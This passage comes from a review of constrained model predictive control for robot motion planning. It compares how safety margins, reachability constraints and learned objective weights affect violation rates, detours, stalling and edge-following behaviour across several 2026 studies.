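Younger kept the constraint in every test and varied the margin, the distance the robot had to keep from each hazard. In the easier of two tasks, the convex planner with a sampled start had a violation in 57% of episodes with no margin and in 7% with a 50 cm margin. Many runs on Cube were also unsafe when the constraint had no margin. The average reward in Younger's easier task was highest with a 10 cm margin, at 1.9, and fell to 0.6 at 50 cm.

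In the harder task, which had more hazards, margins of 10 and 20 cm reduced the violation rate from 37% to 13%, but a margin of 50 cm raised it to 43%. The 50 cm margin left the robot so little space that in 26% of steps the planner selected a plan that still broke the constraint.

With margins of 10 cm or more, 93–98% of violations followed a plan that already broke the constraint in the model. The plan therefore often gave warning of a violation, but the planner had no fallback. Younger suggests using this warning to switch to a backup controller.

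*Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026) also found that MPC with soft constraints collided in 71% of runs in cluttered surroundings, partly because the optimiser got stuck in local optima. Two planners that used reachability had no collisions and reached the goal in 91% and 96% of runs. They also searched for plans differently from MPC, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reachability.

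### How behaviour changes

Constrained planners often brake earlier, provided the constraint accounts for stopping distance. The position limit on the cart's two-step plan did not account for it. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) adds a constraint based on whether the robot can stay safe beyond the end of the plan. Its robot kept a larger average distance from obstacles than a robot using ordinary MPC, and its plans hit the actuator limits less often.

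Constraints can also cause detours. On Rope, SLS² lifted the rope over the bump, while the unconstrained planner, with the same goal, dragged it into the bump. The extra distance is worthwhile if the robot still reaches the goal, but a detour may break another constraint, as when TierCEM left its lane to avoid a forbidden region.

If no safe route makes progress within the horizon, the robot may stall. Wu and colleagues compared their planner, which uses learned weights in its objective, with one that had the same constraints but fixed weights. The fixed-weight planner waited in front of moving obstacles and reached the goal in only 7 of 20 runs, while the learned-weight planner always reached it. The fixed-weight planner also spent 51% of its time at low speed, compared with 18% for the other. Since both planners had the same constraints, the constraints alone didn't cause the stalling.

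An overcautious constraint can keep a robot from completing its run. When Wu and colleagues replaced the robot's exact shape with an enclosing rectangle, the robot completed only two of four runs, and its smallest distance from an obstacle was no larger than with the exact shape. The reachability dissertation describes a similar problem in dense crowds, where a planner that prepares for the worst possible movement of every person may find no way forward.

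Constrained robots also tend to travel close to the limit when the most rewarding route lies beyond it. *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) shows an extreme case in a simulated spacecraft approach. A filter around a controller that did not account for the constraints kept the spacecraft safe, but it moved along the edge of the safe set with frequent corrections and rapidly changing commands. An MPC planner with the constraints built in could account for them before the spacecraft reached the edge.
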